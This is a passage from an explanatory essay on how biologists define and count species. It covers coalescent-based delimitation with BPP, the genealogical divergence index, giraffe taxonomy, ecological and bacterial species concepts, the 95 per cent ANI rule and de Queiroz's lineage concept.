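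*Computational Performance and Statistical Accuracy of \*BEAST and Comparisons with Other Methods* explains that, until fairly recently, biologists building trees from DNA had to assume that every gene shared the history of the species. The multispecies coalescent is a statistical model that drops this assumption. Jiao, Flouri and Yang (2021), in *Multispecies coalescent and its applications to infer species phylogenies*, describe it as combining the branching of species with the coalescence of gene copies inside each branch. The model therefore predicts conflicting gene trees, and their pattern contains information about when populations split and how large they were.

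Biologists also use the model to decide how many species a sample contains. The best-known program for this is BPP. Given DNA from many places in the genome (loci), BPP calculates the probability that two groups are a single population and the probability that they split at some past date and have exchanged no genes since. When the second is much more probable, many biologists have reported two species. *Phylogenetics in space* classes this as applying a phylogenetic species concept, because the program never examines reproductive barriers, and users infer them from the lack of gene flow.

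In the model, however, a "species" is only a population that has stopped exchanging genes, even briefly, as *Embracing heterogeneity* points out. In *Multispecies coalescent delimits structure, not species*, Sukumaran and Knowles (2017) simulated lineages that begin as incipient species and may later become full species, die out or merge back into their parent, then analysed the simulated DNA with BPP. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *False detection of "true" species under the multi-species coalescent model* (2017), BPP found as many as 5 to 13 times the true number of species, and never too few, though it counted the lineages correctly. Sukumaran and Knowles concluded that such methods detect population structure and cannot separate it from species boundaries.

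Leaché, Zhu and colleagues, including Bruce Rannala and Ziheng Yang, who had developed BPP, defend the method in *The Spectre of Too Many Species* (2018). They object that in the simulation a lineage becomes a full species in a single generation, at a rate that does not depend on how long it has been isolated. The simulation can therefore produce species less than ten generations old, which no taxonomist would recognise. They also point out that becoming a species had no effect on the simulated DNA, so no method could have detected it from the DNA.

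I think the second objection supports Sukumaran and Knowles at least as much as it counts against them. If the change that makes two populations into two species leaves no trace in most of the genome, then most of the genome can't show whether they are two species. In nature it does carry some evidence, because populations that have been apart for longer are usually more isolated reproductively. Campillo and colleagues (2020) compared the methods on fruit flies, for which researchers have measured reproductive isolation in decades of laboratory crosses. BPP placed 80 of their 99 pairs in separate species, and its results agreed with the crosses for roughly three quarters of the pairs. That agreement is useful, but not close enough for BPP to replace the crosses.

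Leaché and colleagues confirmed the main complaint in any case. They simulated two populations that exchange ten migrants in each direction every generation, which should make them one species "by any species definition". Gene copies from different populations are then almost as closely related as copies from the same one. The probability that two copies had coalesced since the split was 62.75 per cent if they came from different populations and 63.21 per cent if they came from the same one. Given enough loci, the analysis would still detect the difference and favour two species. Leaché and colleagues compare this to a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, where enough tosses will reveal the bias without showing that it matters. Allowing for migration in the model would not help, since the two populations are in fact separate, though only slightly.

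In 2017, Jackson and colleagues ran BPP on 50 loci from four human populations, and it returned four species, the largest number possible. Leaché and colleagues later re-analysed this work. John Ray's remark that no one of sound mind would divide people into species by colour applies here too, and the sensible conclusion is that BPP's "species" are not what people usually mean by the word.

*Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation* (Sukumaran, Holder and Knowles, 2021) offers a remedy that treats the splitting of populations and their development into species as separate processes. The user specifies whether some of the lineages belong to the same or different species, and the method uses this information to estimate the rest. That seems reasonable, but it means the results depend on the taxonomist's existing judgement about species.

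### An index of divergence

If a test detects splits too small to matter, biologists can instead measure how deep a split is and apply a rule to the measurement. Jackson and colleagues proposed the genealogical divergence index, or gdi, for this purpose. Take two copies of a gene from population A and one from its sister population B. If A and B are really a single population, any two of the three copies are equally likely to coalesce first, so the two from A do so with probability 1/3. If A has been isolated for a very long time, they almost always do. Calling this probability P, the index is (3P − 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1. If the populations have exchanged no genes since they split, it simplifies to

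gdi = 1 − exp(−2τ/θ)

where τ (tau) is the time since the split and θ (theta) is the size of population A, both scaled by the mutation rate. More exactly, τ is the number of mutations expected at a single DNA site since the split, and θ is 4Nμ, where N is the number of breeding animals and μ is the mutation rate per generation. The mutation rate cancels out, so that 2τ/θ is just the number of generations since the split divided by 2N. The formula gives the probability that two copies from A have coalesced more recently than the split.

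By the usual rule, a gdi below 0.2 indicates one species, a gdi above 0.7 indicates two, and anything in between is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues took these limits from an earlier survey of published cases. Without gene flow, the limits correspond to splits about 0.22 and 1.20 times 2N generations ago.

Suppose two sister populations, A and B, split at τ = 0.001. If A has θ = 0.004, then 2τ/θ is 0.5 and its gdi is 0.39, which is ambiguous. If B has θ = 0.001, then 2τ/θ is 2 and its gdi is 0.86, which indicates a distinct species. At a mutation rate of one per hundred million sites per generation, the populations separated 100,000 generations ago, and A has 100,000 breeding animals while B has 25,000. The same split therefore gives different results depending on which population's θ is used. If A were larger still, with θ = 0.01, its gdi would be 0.18. By this index, B would then be a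 different species from A, but A would be the same species as B.

Leaché and colleagues call this kind of result "awkward", and their own simulation nearly produced it. The simulated tree was much like that of the finches, with four populations exchanging genes and an isolated fifth that had branched off from one of them. The isolated population scored above 0.7, whereas the other four, taken together, scored in the ambiguous range. Unlike the asymmetry between the Siberian warblers, this one comes only from the sizes of the two populations, not from gene flow.

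Small populations can also pass the test very quickly. Under the biological species concept, Coyne's lizards did not become a new species just by landing on an island. But if the island supported only 100 breeding lizards, the population would pass the test's 0.7 threshold after about 240 generations.

Leaché and colleagues suggest extra requirements, such as at least 10,000 generations since the split and less than one migrant per generation. Where the populations meet, hybrids should also be less than a tenth as common as random mating would make them. These requirements seem sensible, but the numbers are conventions. Leaché and colleagues also suggest that the wide ambiguous range may reflect how arbitrary the definition of species is, not a defect in the index. They see little controversy about populations that live together and remain genetically distinct, which are the cases Dobzhansky's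 argument covers. The difficulty is mostly with populations that live apart. *Hierarchical Heuristic Species Delimitation Under the Multispecies Coalescent Model with Migration* describes their species status as arbitrary.

### What a change of concept does to the number of species

Biologists have long expected phylogenetic concepts to produce more and smaller species. Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues checked this in *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (2004) by searching the literature for groups of organisms that taxonomists had classified under both a phylogenetic and a non-phylogenetic concept. The phylogenetic classifications had 48 per cent more species, with smaller populations and ranges. Dividing the same territory among 148 species instead of 100 reduces the average range by about a third. This affects which species count as endangered.

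The survey probably overstates the effect of the species concept alone, because the increase also reflects other factors. Taxonomists are more likely to revise a group if they already suspect it contains unrecognised species, and a revision usually brings new specimens or DNA as well as a new definition.

Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, avoided selection bias by drawing 200 species at random from a list of 9,159. Three of them each took a third of the sample and examined museum specimens from across each species' range. They counted populations as separate phylogenetic species if the populations differed qualitatively in plumage pattern, colour or shape, and ignored differences in size and shade. The populations also had to be geographically separate or meet in a zone that was narrow compared with their ranges.

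The study found an average of 1.97 phylogenetic species for each species on the list. Extrapolated to the whole list, this gives 18,043 species of birds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15,845 to 20,470. The increase was uneven. At one extreme, a single species became eleven, but 59 per cent of the sampled birds remained single species, so most questions of the form "are these two birds the same species?" would get the same answer as before.

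A separate analysis used mitochondrial DNA from published studies of 437 species and found 2.4 distinct groups per species. Barrowclough and colleagues regard the rough agreement between the plumage and DNA results as striking. I am less sure what it shows. They acknowledge that researchers tend to choose species for genetic study because they expect interesting geographic variation, which would raise the figure. The genetic groups also had to be monophyletic on the mitochondrial tree, which is closer to Mishler and Donoghue's criterion than to Cracraft's, and as the bears show, mitochondrial DNA can have a different history from the rest of the genome. The two analyses therefore reached similar totals by applying different phylogenetic concepts to different birds, and might have produced different boundaries if applied to the same birds.

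Different taxonomists may not apply the concept in the same way. The three examiners averaged 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48 phylogenetic species per listed species, which extrapolate to about 15,200, 16,200 and 22,700 species of birds. Barrowclough and colleagues report that the three distributions do not differ significantly, and conclude that taxonomists will apply the concept more or less consistently. But each examiner looked at fewer than 70 birds, so only a large difference would have reached significance. Cracraft, who proposed the concept, had the highest average. This could be chance, since each examiner looked at different birds, but they could easily have checked by having all three examine the same ones.

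### How many species of giraffe there are

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, long treated giraffes as one species with nine subspecies. According to Good Morning America's *4 giraffe species officially recognized*, in 2016 researchers first published genetic data suggesting deeper divisions. Later studies found different numbers of species.

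*A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods* (2020) analysed 21 stretches of non-coding nuclear DNA from giraffes, using several programs based on the multispecies coalescent. BPP and another program gave the highest possible support to a division into three species. A third program favoured five, and when the researchers tested that division with the first two programs, it also received the highest possible support. They then looked for mutations that every member of a group has and no other giraffe does. The Masai giraffe had seven, all in one gene, and the southern giraffe had twelve, spread over four genes. The other three groups had none, which the researchers took to mean that these groups had never been completely isolated from each other. If species need fixed differences, those three groups are best treated as one, which makes three species of giraffe.

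The IUCN's specialist group on giraffes settled on four species. IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* was published on 21 August 2025, and Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species* lists the four as the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes. The evidence included DNA from giraffes in 21 African countries and a study of their skulls. The four-way division separates the reticulated giraffe from the northern giraffe, which the three-way division does not, and keeps the West African giraffe within the northern species, unlike the five-way division.

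| Are these the same species? | One species (before 2025) | Three species | Four species (IUCN, 2025) | Five species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masai and southern giraffes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Northern and reticulated giraffes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| West African and other northern giraffes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Interbreeding gives no simple way to choose. Zoos have often bred reticulated giraffes with northern ones, but fertile offspring from captive crosses do not show whether the animals would interbreed in the wild.

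Good Morning America quotes the conservationist Julian Fennessy asking "how could we have overlooked something so fundamental?" Biologists had already named all four kinds of giraffe as subspecies, but before 2016 they did not know how deep the genetic divisions went. The DNA does not show how deep a division must be to separate two species, so taxonomists who set that depth differently will count different numbers of giraffe species from the same data. The specialist group says it will keep reviewing the evidence and revise its classification if necessary.

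## Species as occupants of a niche, and species among microbes

Supporters of the ecological species concept identify species by what keeps each group distinct. They hold that natural selection does this by adapting each group to its own way of life. The rival counts of giraffe species are based instead on the depth of genetic divisions.

In 1976 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the ecological species concept, which defines a species as a lineage, or a closely related set of lineages, whose adaptive zone differs at least slightly from those of other lineages in its range and which evolves separately from lineages outside that range. An adaptive zone is roughly a niche, meaning the resources an organism lives on and the predators, parasites and physical conditions it faces.

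### Oaks that exchange genes

Van Valen's main example was two North American oaks: the swamp white oak, which favours wet ground, and the bur oak, which tolerates much drier soils. He suggested that bur oaks in Quebec may exchange many more genes with nearby swamp white oaks than with bur oaks in Texas. If so, grouping trees by gene exchange would put the Quebec bur oaks with the wrong species.

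The observation goes back to the botanist William Burger, who studied the two oaks around Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. According to Hipp, in *Evolving on two fronts*, Burger found that the oaks differed clearly in form and habitat but that very little stopped them from interbreeding. Intermediate trees grew at both sites where botanists had reported hybrids. They seemed as healthy as the others, and their acorns germinated as readily.

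Van Valen explains why the oaks stay distinct by stabilising selection, which favours the form that suits a niche and removes departures from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of the gene copies in a stand of swamp white oaks come from bur oaks in each generation. Where the bur oak version of a gene makes no difference to survival, half of any difference between the stand and the bur oaks disappears in about 69 generations. Where each copy of the bur oak version reduces a tree's expected offspring by 10 per cent, selection holds the frequency of those copies at about the rate of arrival divided by the reduction in offspring, 0.01/0.1, or 10 per cent. The two oaks can therefore remain different in the genes that fit them to their soils while the rest of their DNA mixes. If the rate of arrival were higher than the reduction in offspring, the bur oak version would take over.

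This explanation is compatible with Coyne's, since selection against hybrids is one of his barriers. But Burger's evidence does not settle Coyne's doubts about the amount of gene flow between oaks, because healthy-looking hybrids and sprouting acorns do not show how many hybrids survive to reproduce over an oak's long life.

### Selection without sex

Stabilising selection does not require mating. An asexual dandelion poorly suited to its meadow still leaves fewer descendants, so the ecological concept can group dandelions into species where Mayr's definition cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters prefer the concept for this generality. Asexual reproduction is the most common form of reproduction on Earth, so on a strict interbreeding definition most organisms belong to no species. Adaptation to separate niches, unlike barriers to breeding, could also explain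 any distinct clusters that asexual organisms form.

### The trouble with counting niches

Biologists have no agreed way to count niches. The North American flies that feed on apples and those that feed on hawthorns occupy separate niches if each kind of fruit counts as a niche, but share one if the niche is fruit in general. Almost any two populations live in slightly different conditions, so a biologist who defines niches narrowly enough will classify them as separate species.

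One interbreeding population can also occupy several niches. In the black-bellied seedcracker, an African forest finch, large-billed birds specialise in hard seeds and small-billed birds in soft ones. They mate without regard to bill size, and both kinds can hatch in the same nest. Even a single animal can change niche, as when a leaf-eating caterpillar becomes a nectar-drinking butterfly.

A defender can reply that a niche belongs to a whole lineage, so the seedcrackers' niche includes both kinds of seed. That is reasonable, but the biologist must then first identify the lineage by breeding or descent, so the niche no longer defines the species. *The Driving Force* (1990) argues more broadly that biologists should keep the criteria for recognising species separate from theories of why species exist, to avoid circularity. On this view, the ecological and biological concepts are models, not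 definitions, and should be judged by how well they make sense of observations. The oaks fit this view fairly well, since botanists could tell them apart by leaf and acorn before anyone had explained why they stay distinct.

### Sweeps through a bacterial niche

Microbiologists have a more exact version of the ecological concept, which relies on a process called periodic selection. Macmillan's *What, if anything, is a bacterial species?* describes this process in laboratory cultures, where genetic diversity rises gradually and then collapses when a successful variant outcompetes the rest.

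Bacteria reproduce by dividing, and each daughter cell inherits a copy of the whole genome. Suppose a mutation lets one cell in a pond take up a sugar faster than its neighbours. Its descendants replace the other cells that live on that sugar, and they all carry the rest of its genome, including any mutations that did nothing useful. Cells that live on something else do not compete with the mutant, so they keep their diversity. After many such sweeps, the bacteria within each niche are closely alike and have become more different from those in other niches.

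The microbiologist Frederick Cohan calls a population that these sweeps hold together an ecotype, and he treats ecotypes as bacterial species. According to CSHL Press' *In Asexual Organisms, Species Can Be Defined as Ecotypes*, one advantage of his approach is that ecotypes should show up as clusters of similar DNA, so a microbiologist can look for the clusters first and then check whether they differ in their way of life. Cohan thinks a typical named species of bacteria contains many ecotypes and is more like a genus. The boundaries between ecotypes are not permanent, though. If two ecotypes use the same resources in different proportions, an exceptionally fit mutant from one can wipe out the other.

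### Bacteria that recombine

Bacteria are not strictly clonal. In homologous recombination, a cell takes in DNA from another and uses it to replace the matching stretch of its own. In 1991 Daniel Dykhuizen and Louis Green proposed that bacterial species are groups whose genomes can recombine in this way, which is the nearest equivalent to Mayr's definition for organisms that do not mate. Frequent recombination also weakens Cohan's selective sweeps, because a useful gene can spread through a population without the rest of the genome in which it arose, and the population keeps most of its diversity.

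Some recent evidence favours the recombination concept. Why Evolution Is True's *Do “asexual” bacteria form biological species?* (2024) describes a study in which bacteria fell largely into clusters that do not exchange genes with each other. Coyne thinks the results are good for bacteria, but that the researchers go too far in extending them to life in general, since other asexual organisms, such as the microscopic bdelloid rotifers, may behave differently.

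The recombination and ecotype concepts can classify the same bacteria differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Camilla Nesbø and colleagues (2006), who compared strains from four lineages of *Thermotoga*, a genus of bacteria that live in very hot places. The lineages came from widely separated parts of the world and differed in physiology and in 3 to 20 per cent of their genes. On average, the genes shared by any two lineages matched at no more than 96 per cent of positions. By most definitions then in use, the lineages were different ecotypes and different species. Yet Nesbø and colleagues found compelling evidence that they had recombined, which is a reason to count them as one species on the recombination concept. Evidence of past recombination does not show that it is frequent, so a microbiologist who wanted to treat the lineages as separate species could require more genetic exchange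 than was found in *Thermotoga*, just as ornithologists tolerate some hybridisation between bird species.

The opposite conflict arises when a group that recombines freely contains several ecotypes. Cohan Lab's *Recombination Does Not Hinder Prokaryotic Speciation* (2015) discusses a study of two coexisting lineages that differed ecologically and rarely recombined with each other. The researchers concluded that the lineages could diverge only because they had stopped recombining frequently. Cohan's group objects that the researchers never checked for ecological divergence within each lineage, where recombination was much more common. The group examines this question in *Synechococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium that lives in hot springs.

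Recombination can also stop in some parts of a genome before others. Evolving Thoughts discusses a study of *Escherichia* and *Salmonella*, two related genera of gut bacteria, whose chromosomes separated piece by piece over about 70 million years. Regions carrying genes specific to one lineage became isolated first, while other regions went on recombining. The recombination concept works well for the two groups now, but during those 70 million years the answer to "same species?" would have depended on which part of the chromosome a biologist looked at.

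Ramon Rosselló-Mora and Rudolf Amann proposed a third definition in 2001, partly to avoid these difficulties. Their phylo-phenetic concept requires the members of a species to share a common ancestry, have similar genomes, and differ from their relatives in some observable trait. It is meant to give doctors and laboratory scientists a stable classification, and it does not depend on a theory of what holds a bacterial species together.

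### One genome with several histories

Stability is hard to achieve because bacteria also acquire genes from distant relatives, a process called lateral gene transfer. DNA can pass between cells in contact, travel inside a virus, or enter from the surroundings after another cell has died. Suppose a gut bacterium acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated species. A tree drawn from that gene puts the bacterium next to the donor, while a tree drawn from the genes it inherited at cell division puts it next to its sister cells. Each tree is a correct history of the genes used to draw it.

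*Rapid Radiations Outweigh Reticulations During the Evolution of a 750-Million-Year-Old Lineage* reports that transfers between distant relatives usually involve accessory genes, which some strains have and others lack. Core genes, which all the strains share, mostly move between close relatives. Microbiologists can therefore reduce the conflict by classifying with core genes, but these may be a small part of what the bacteria carry. *Population and herbarium genomics provide a comprehensive framework for a revision*, a study of the photosynthetic bacterial genus *Microcoleus*, counts 133,737 different genes across all the strains. Only 639 are core genes, so a classification based on them describes the ancestry of roughly one gene in 200. The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky concludes in *‘Species’ Begone?* that the problem with bacterial species is "too many answers".

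### The 95 per cent rule

In practice, most microbiologists now sort microbes into species by comparing whole genomes, usually by average nucleotide identity (ANI). A program cuts one genome into fragments, finds the best match for each in the other genome, discards fragments with no good match, and averages the percentage of identical DNA letters in the rest. Microbes whose genomes have an ANI of about 95 per cent or more count as one species. *EvANI benchmarking workflow for evolutionary distance estimation* traces the measure to DNA–DNA hybridisation, an older laboratory technique that tested how well the DNA of two bacteria would pair up. Biologists chose the cut-off to reproduce the species that the older technique had identified.

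ANI is calculated only from the DNA that two genomes share, so a pair can score 99 per cent even though each has hundreds of genes that the other lacks. Like the thresholds for ring species, the rule is also not transitive. If strain B differs from A at 4 per cent of positions and from C at another 4 per cent, then A and C can differ at 8 per cent and miss the cut-off. Such chains would be rare if bacteria fell into tight clusters with almost nothing in between.

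### Whether the gap is real

Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018), in *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*, wrote a program fast enough to compare nearly 90,000 genomes, making about 8 billion comparisons. Only 0.2 per cent of these gave an ANI between 83 and 95 per cent. Most were below 83 per cent, and there was a second peak above 95. The 95 per cent rule also agreed well with existing names. Of the pairs with the same species name, 98.5 per cent had an ANI of at least 95 per cent, and of the pairs that reached 95 per cent, 93.1 per cent had the same name.

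Murray, Gao and Wu (2021), in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species*, replied that the gap could come from the choice of genomes. Researchers repeatedly sequence the bacteria that matter to medicine and industry, so public databases contain many near-duplicates. Murray and colleagues simulated a family tree of 3,000 bacteria that branched at a constant rate and had no natural clusters. When they gave 30 of the bacteria two very close relatives each, a second peak appeared at the high end of the similarity range. Even without these added relatives, only 0.11 per cent of the simulated pairs had a similarity between 83 and 95 per cent, because most pairs on any large tree are distant relatives. The rarity of intermediate values is therefore weak evidence of a gap.

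Murray and colleagues repeated the comparison with names using 3,000 genomes, chosen to be as diverse as possible, and matched each with its closest relative in a larger set. The two measures of agreement fell to 73.4 and 83.3 per cent.

Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (*Reply to*, 2021) argue that this kind of sampling can hide a real gap. A biologist who sequenced one human and one chimpanzee would find them about 98.5 per cent identical, and might take them for members of one variable species. Their better evidence comes from DNA extracted directly from seawater, soil and the human gut, which does not depend on which bacteria people choose to grow. Most of these fragments match a reference genome either very closely or poorly, and few are between 85 and 95 per cent identical to it.

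That evidence answers much of the sampling objection, but mainly for bacteria living in the same place. Murray and colleagues point out that a cluster found in the gut need not mark the limits of a species that also lives in water and soil. *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* reports that lake bacteria remain in separate clusters even when researchers pool DNA from several continents. Earlier work on marine bacteria, however, suggested a more continuous pattern at that scale.

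Rodriguez-R and colleagues say they never meant 95 per cent as a hard cut-off. They put the boundary at around 90 to 92 per cent for some marine microbes, while strains of the anthrax bacterium are more than 99 per cent identical. They also say that grouping genomes into species is arbitrary without information about abundance and ecology. Following their advice brings back some of the ecological concept, because microbiologists must again ask whether two populations live in the same way.

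### Where recent studies put the boundary

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found boundaries, though at different levels of identity. *Promiscuous and genome-wide recombination underlies the sequence-discrete species of the SAR11 lineage* examined 105 genomes, each from a single cell, from a very abundant group of ocean bacteria. It found a gap between about 86 and 91 per cent identity. The number of genomes from each subgroup roughly matched its abundance in the water, so sampling bias is a less likely explanation for this gap than for gaps in public databases.

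Other researchers define groups by recent gene flow and then measure identity within them. *Population Ecology of Glacier Bacteria from the View of Gene Flow* identifies 18 populations this way in the genus *Cryobacterium*, each with an internal identity of at least 97.82 per cent. The 95 per cent rule would probably merge some of them. *Reassessing taxonomy and virulence in the Fusobacterium nucleatum group* reports that in *Fusobacterium*, a genus that includes human pathogens, groups defined by gene flow closely matched those defined by the rule. In *Microcoleus*, gene flow was higher within every species than between species, but three species did not fit a definition based on common ancestry.

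These results are stronger evidence against a universal numerical cutoff than against the existence of bacterial species. The amount of identical DNA that a cell needs for recombination varies between lineages, which may be why the boundaries vary too. Selection and recombination can also work together to produce a boundary. *Life in sediments fosters ‘sexual’ speciation in the Shewanella baltica complex* describes three groups of bacteria diverging side by side through both recombination and ecological specialisation. Cohan's concept and the recombination concept may eventually give the same answer about these groups, but they could give different answers while the groups are still separating.

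Even a small change in the cut-off can affect species names. *Aeromonas* is a genus of water bacteria, some of which infect people. *An integrated genomic framework for Aeromonas genomic species delineation* reports that two major databases identify some *Aeromonas* species differently because one uses a cut-off of 96 per cent and the other 95.

### *Escherichia coli* and *Shigella*

In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, 6.9 per cent of the pairs that reached 95 per cent had different species names. Pairs of *Escherichia coli* and *Shigella* accounted for 5.6 of those 6.9 percentage points. Most strains of *E. coli* live harmlessly in the gut, while *Shigella* causes dysentery. Hybridisation experiments in the 1970s showed that the two are close enough to be one species. Later genetic work showed that *Shigella* strains arose several times within *E. coli*, as separate lineages acquired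 a ring of DNA that lets them invade the cells of the gut wall.

Bacteriologists kept the name *Shigella* largely because doctors associate it with a particular disease, and renaming it could cause dangerous confusion. But the disease does not cleanly separate *Shigella* from *E. coli*, because some strains that carry the same ring of DNA as *Shigella* and cause a similar disease have always been called *E. coli*.

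The ecological concept partly supports the doctors, since living inside human cells is a different way of life from living in the gut's contents. But the *Shigella* strains do not form a single lineage, so under Van Valen's definition they would be several species or none.

The 95 per cent rule would split some named species and merge others. *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, includes groups that *Major genetic discontinuity and novel toxigenic species in Clostridioides difficile taxonomy* places well below the threshold.

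| Pair | Identity (ANI) | Same species by usual name? | Same species by the 95 per cent rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* and *Shigella* | Above 95% | No | Yes |
| Human and cattle tuberculosis bacteria | 99.6% | No | Yes |
| *C. difficile* clade 1 and cryptic clade I | About 91% | Yes | No |
| Human and chimpanzee | About 98.5% | No | Yes, if the rule applied to animals |

A hospital laboratory that reported *Shigella* as *E. coli* would be following the genomic evidence, but a doctor might think the report meant a harmless gut bacterium. The laboratory could avoid this by naming the strain and the disease it causes, and the doctor would then not need to know which species concept the laboratory had used.

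## Why the definitions agree on most cases and disagree at the margins

Supporters of every species concept agree that a lion and a dandelion are different species and that two lions from one pride are the same species, but taxonomists disagree about giraffes, and doctors and microbiologists disagree about *Shigella*. Kevin de Queiroz explains both the agreement and the disagreement in *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences* (2005). He thinks that all modern species concepts share one idea, the general lineage concept, which defines a species as a segment of a population lineage that evolves separately from other such lineages. Supporters of each concept add a further requirement, such as reproductive isolation, a fixed character or a distinct niche.

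A lineage in his sense is a line of populations connected by ancestry and descent, and it need not include all of an ancestor's descendants. So the brown-capped mainland finches can be one lineage without the red-capped island birds that descend from them.

De Queiroz supports his claim by examining the papers that proposed the definitions. Van Valen's ecological definition opens by calling a species a lineage. Mayr's refers to populations, and de Queiroz regards a population as a lineage seen at one moment. The evidence is weaker for definitions that sort organisms only by overall resemblance. He correctly says that these do not contradict the lineage idea, but a definition that leaves out ancestry is compatible with many other ideas too.

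### One split, step by step

De Queiroz argues that the added requirements conflict because diverging lineages meet them at different times. Suppose a river changes course and divides a population of beetles, leaving 50,000 breeding beetles on each bank. The order and dates below are invented, except for the last date, which follows from the population sizes.

| Generations since the split | What has happened | Concept that now counts two species |
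|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Northern beetles are slightly larger on average | Resemblance (separate clusters of similar organisms) |
| 20,000 | Every northern beetle has a yellow spot and no southern beetle does | Diagnosable (Cracraft) |
| 60,000 | Northern beetles feed on willow, southern beetles on birch | Ecological |
| 150,000 | Beetles from opposite banks will not mate, even in the same cage | Biological |
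| 500,000 | At about 96 per cent of genes, all copies on each bank descend from one copy that lived there after the split | Exclusive ancestry (Baum and Shaw), if it allows a few exceptions |

At generation 1,000 the beetles are one species under all five concepts, and at generation 600,000 they are two species under all five. At generation 100,000 a northern and a southern beetle are the same species under the biological concept but different species under the ecological one. De Queiroz calls the period when the concepts disagree a grey zone.

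The grey zone also explains why the concepts agree so often. The beetles take half a million generations to cross it, which is short compared with the age of most splits. Lions and dandelions are long past it, since their ancestors separated more than a billion years ago, and two lions from one pride belong to a population that has not begun to split. Pairs in the grey zone are mostly close relatives, which are also the pairs people are most likely to ask about.

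The order in which differences arise varies from group to group. The sticklebacks in British Columbia's lakes occupy separate niches but still interbreed. The grey shrike-thrush, an Australian songbird, diverged genetically before it diverged in appearance. *Pleistocene-dated biogeographic barriers drove divergence within the Australo-Papuan region* reports that the bird's five subspecies are genetically distinct, with little gene flow between them. The mainland subspecies nevertheless look much the same, so a museum taxonomist would probably see one species there, while a geneticist might see several.

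### When gene flow stops

Roux, Fraïsse and colleagues (2016), in *Shedding Light on the Grey Zone of Speciation*, looked for the grey zone in animals. They compared the DNA of 61 pairs of populations or species, including oysters, ants, penguins and gorillas, and estimated whether the members of each pair still exchange genes.

They measured divergence at synonymous sites, the positions in a gene where a change of DNA letter does not alter the protein. Selection has little effect on most such changes, so they build up fairly steadily. Net synonymous divergence is the average difference between the two populations minus the average difference within them. If two beetles from opposite banks differ at 1.2 per cent of these sites, and two beetles from the same bank differ at 0.5 per cent, the net divergence is 0.7 per cent. Across the pairs studied, it ranged from 0.005 per cent between French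 and Danish oysters to about 31 per cent between two species of slipper limpet.

Roux and colleagues tested for gene flow by simulating DNA under five histories of two populations. In one, the populations had never split. In the other four, they had split and then either stayed apart, exchanged genes only at first, exchanged genes throughout, or met again after a period of isolation. They then checked which histories best reproduced the real data. When they tested the method on 116,000 simulated data sets, it almost never gave a wrong answer, though about 0.4 per cent of the results were inconclusive.

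All 22 pairs with a net divergence below 0.5 per cent still exchanged genes. Of the 27 pairs above 2 per cent, 23 were isolated and 4 were unclear. Elsewhere, however, the paper lists one pair of sea fans above 2 per cent as still exchanging some genes, so the upper limit is not quite sharp. Of the 12 pairs in between, 7 exchanged genes, 2 were isolated and 3 were unclear. In all 7 that exchanged genes, some parts of the genome crossed between the populations much more easily than others, so whether the populations exchange genes depends on which genes are examined. These 7 pairs include two common species of mussel.

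The results often did not match the species names. Taxonomists treat eastern and western gorillas as two species, and the animals look different, but their divergence is below 0.5 per cent and the method detected gene flow across the whole genome. The two live hundreds of kilometres apart, so this gene flow must be recent on a genetic time scale rather than ongoing. Conversely, six of the 35 pairs that shared a species name were isolated, including the northern and southern populations of one marine worm, whose divergence is above 2 per cent.

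The study supports de Queiroz's timeline only in part. Roux and colleagues found that gene flow stops at different amounts of divergence in different animals, but they did not measure niches or fixed characters, so their results don't show when those appear. Some pairs between 0.5 and 2 per cent divergence are also not doubtful. Humans and chimpanzees would probably fall inside that range, and nobody doubts that they are different species.

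Some biologists nevertheless treat the two limits as a rule. *Ten years of demographic modelling of divergence and speciation in the sea* describes a review that classed pairs of marine populations as one species below 0.5 per cent divergence and two species above 2 per cent. Pairs that had separated and later met again occurred across the whole range, so that kind of history does not determine how far a pair has diverged.

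More DNA data would resolve some of the unclear pairs but not the mixed genomes. According to *One species or four?*, a study of South American fishes, biologists would still disagree about which groups are species even if they had documented every organism completely.

### Whether every separate lineage is a species

The general lineage concept is limited to what the rival concepts have in common. De Queiroz goes further and proposes a unified concept, in which evolving separately is the only property a lineage needs to be a species. Reproductive isolation, distinctness and the other properties become evidence that two lineages have separated. They can also be used to name special kinds of species, such as "reproductively isolated species". He compares these properties to sexual maturity, which biologists use to distinguish some organisms from others without denying that the immature ones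 are organisms.

Supporters of the rival concepts can object that their disagreement was never about evidence, so further facts would not settle it. For example, Coyne's island lizards would still breed with mainland lizards if the two met. Under the biological concept they belong to the mainland species, but under the unified concept they become a separate species as soon as they evolve separately.

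The objection seems right. The unified concept adds a row to the beetles' timeline at generation zero, when the river moves, so it is one more candidate alongside the others. De Queiroz in effect accepts this, since he says the unified concept, unlike the general one, includes a view on which properties are necessary. Butlin and Stankowski add that a concept cannot be refuted as a hypothesis can, and that biologists should judge it by whether it helps make sense of the natural world. The biological concept helps explain why blackbirds and starlings stay distinct in the same wood, whereas knowing only that they are separate lineages does not.

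Another objection is that separateness comes in degrees, so de Queiroz cannot say when one lineage has become two without bringing back the disputed properties. A standard formula in population genetics shows the degrees. If many populations of equal size exchange *m* migrants each per generation, the long-run genetic difference between them, on a scale from 0 (alike) to 1 (nothing shared), is about

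1 / (1 + 4*m*)

The difference is about 0.02 with ten migrants per generation, 0.2 with one, 0.71 with one every ten generations, and 0.96 with one every hundred. It rises smoothly as migration falls, and the formula has no threshold at which one lineage becomes two.

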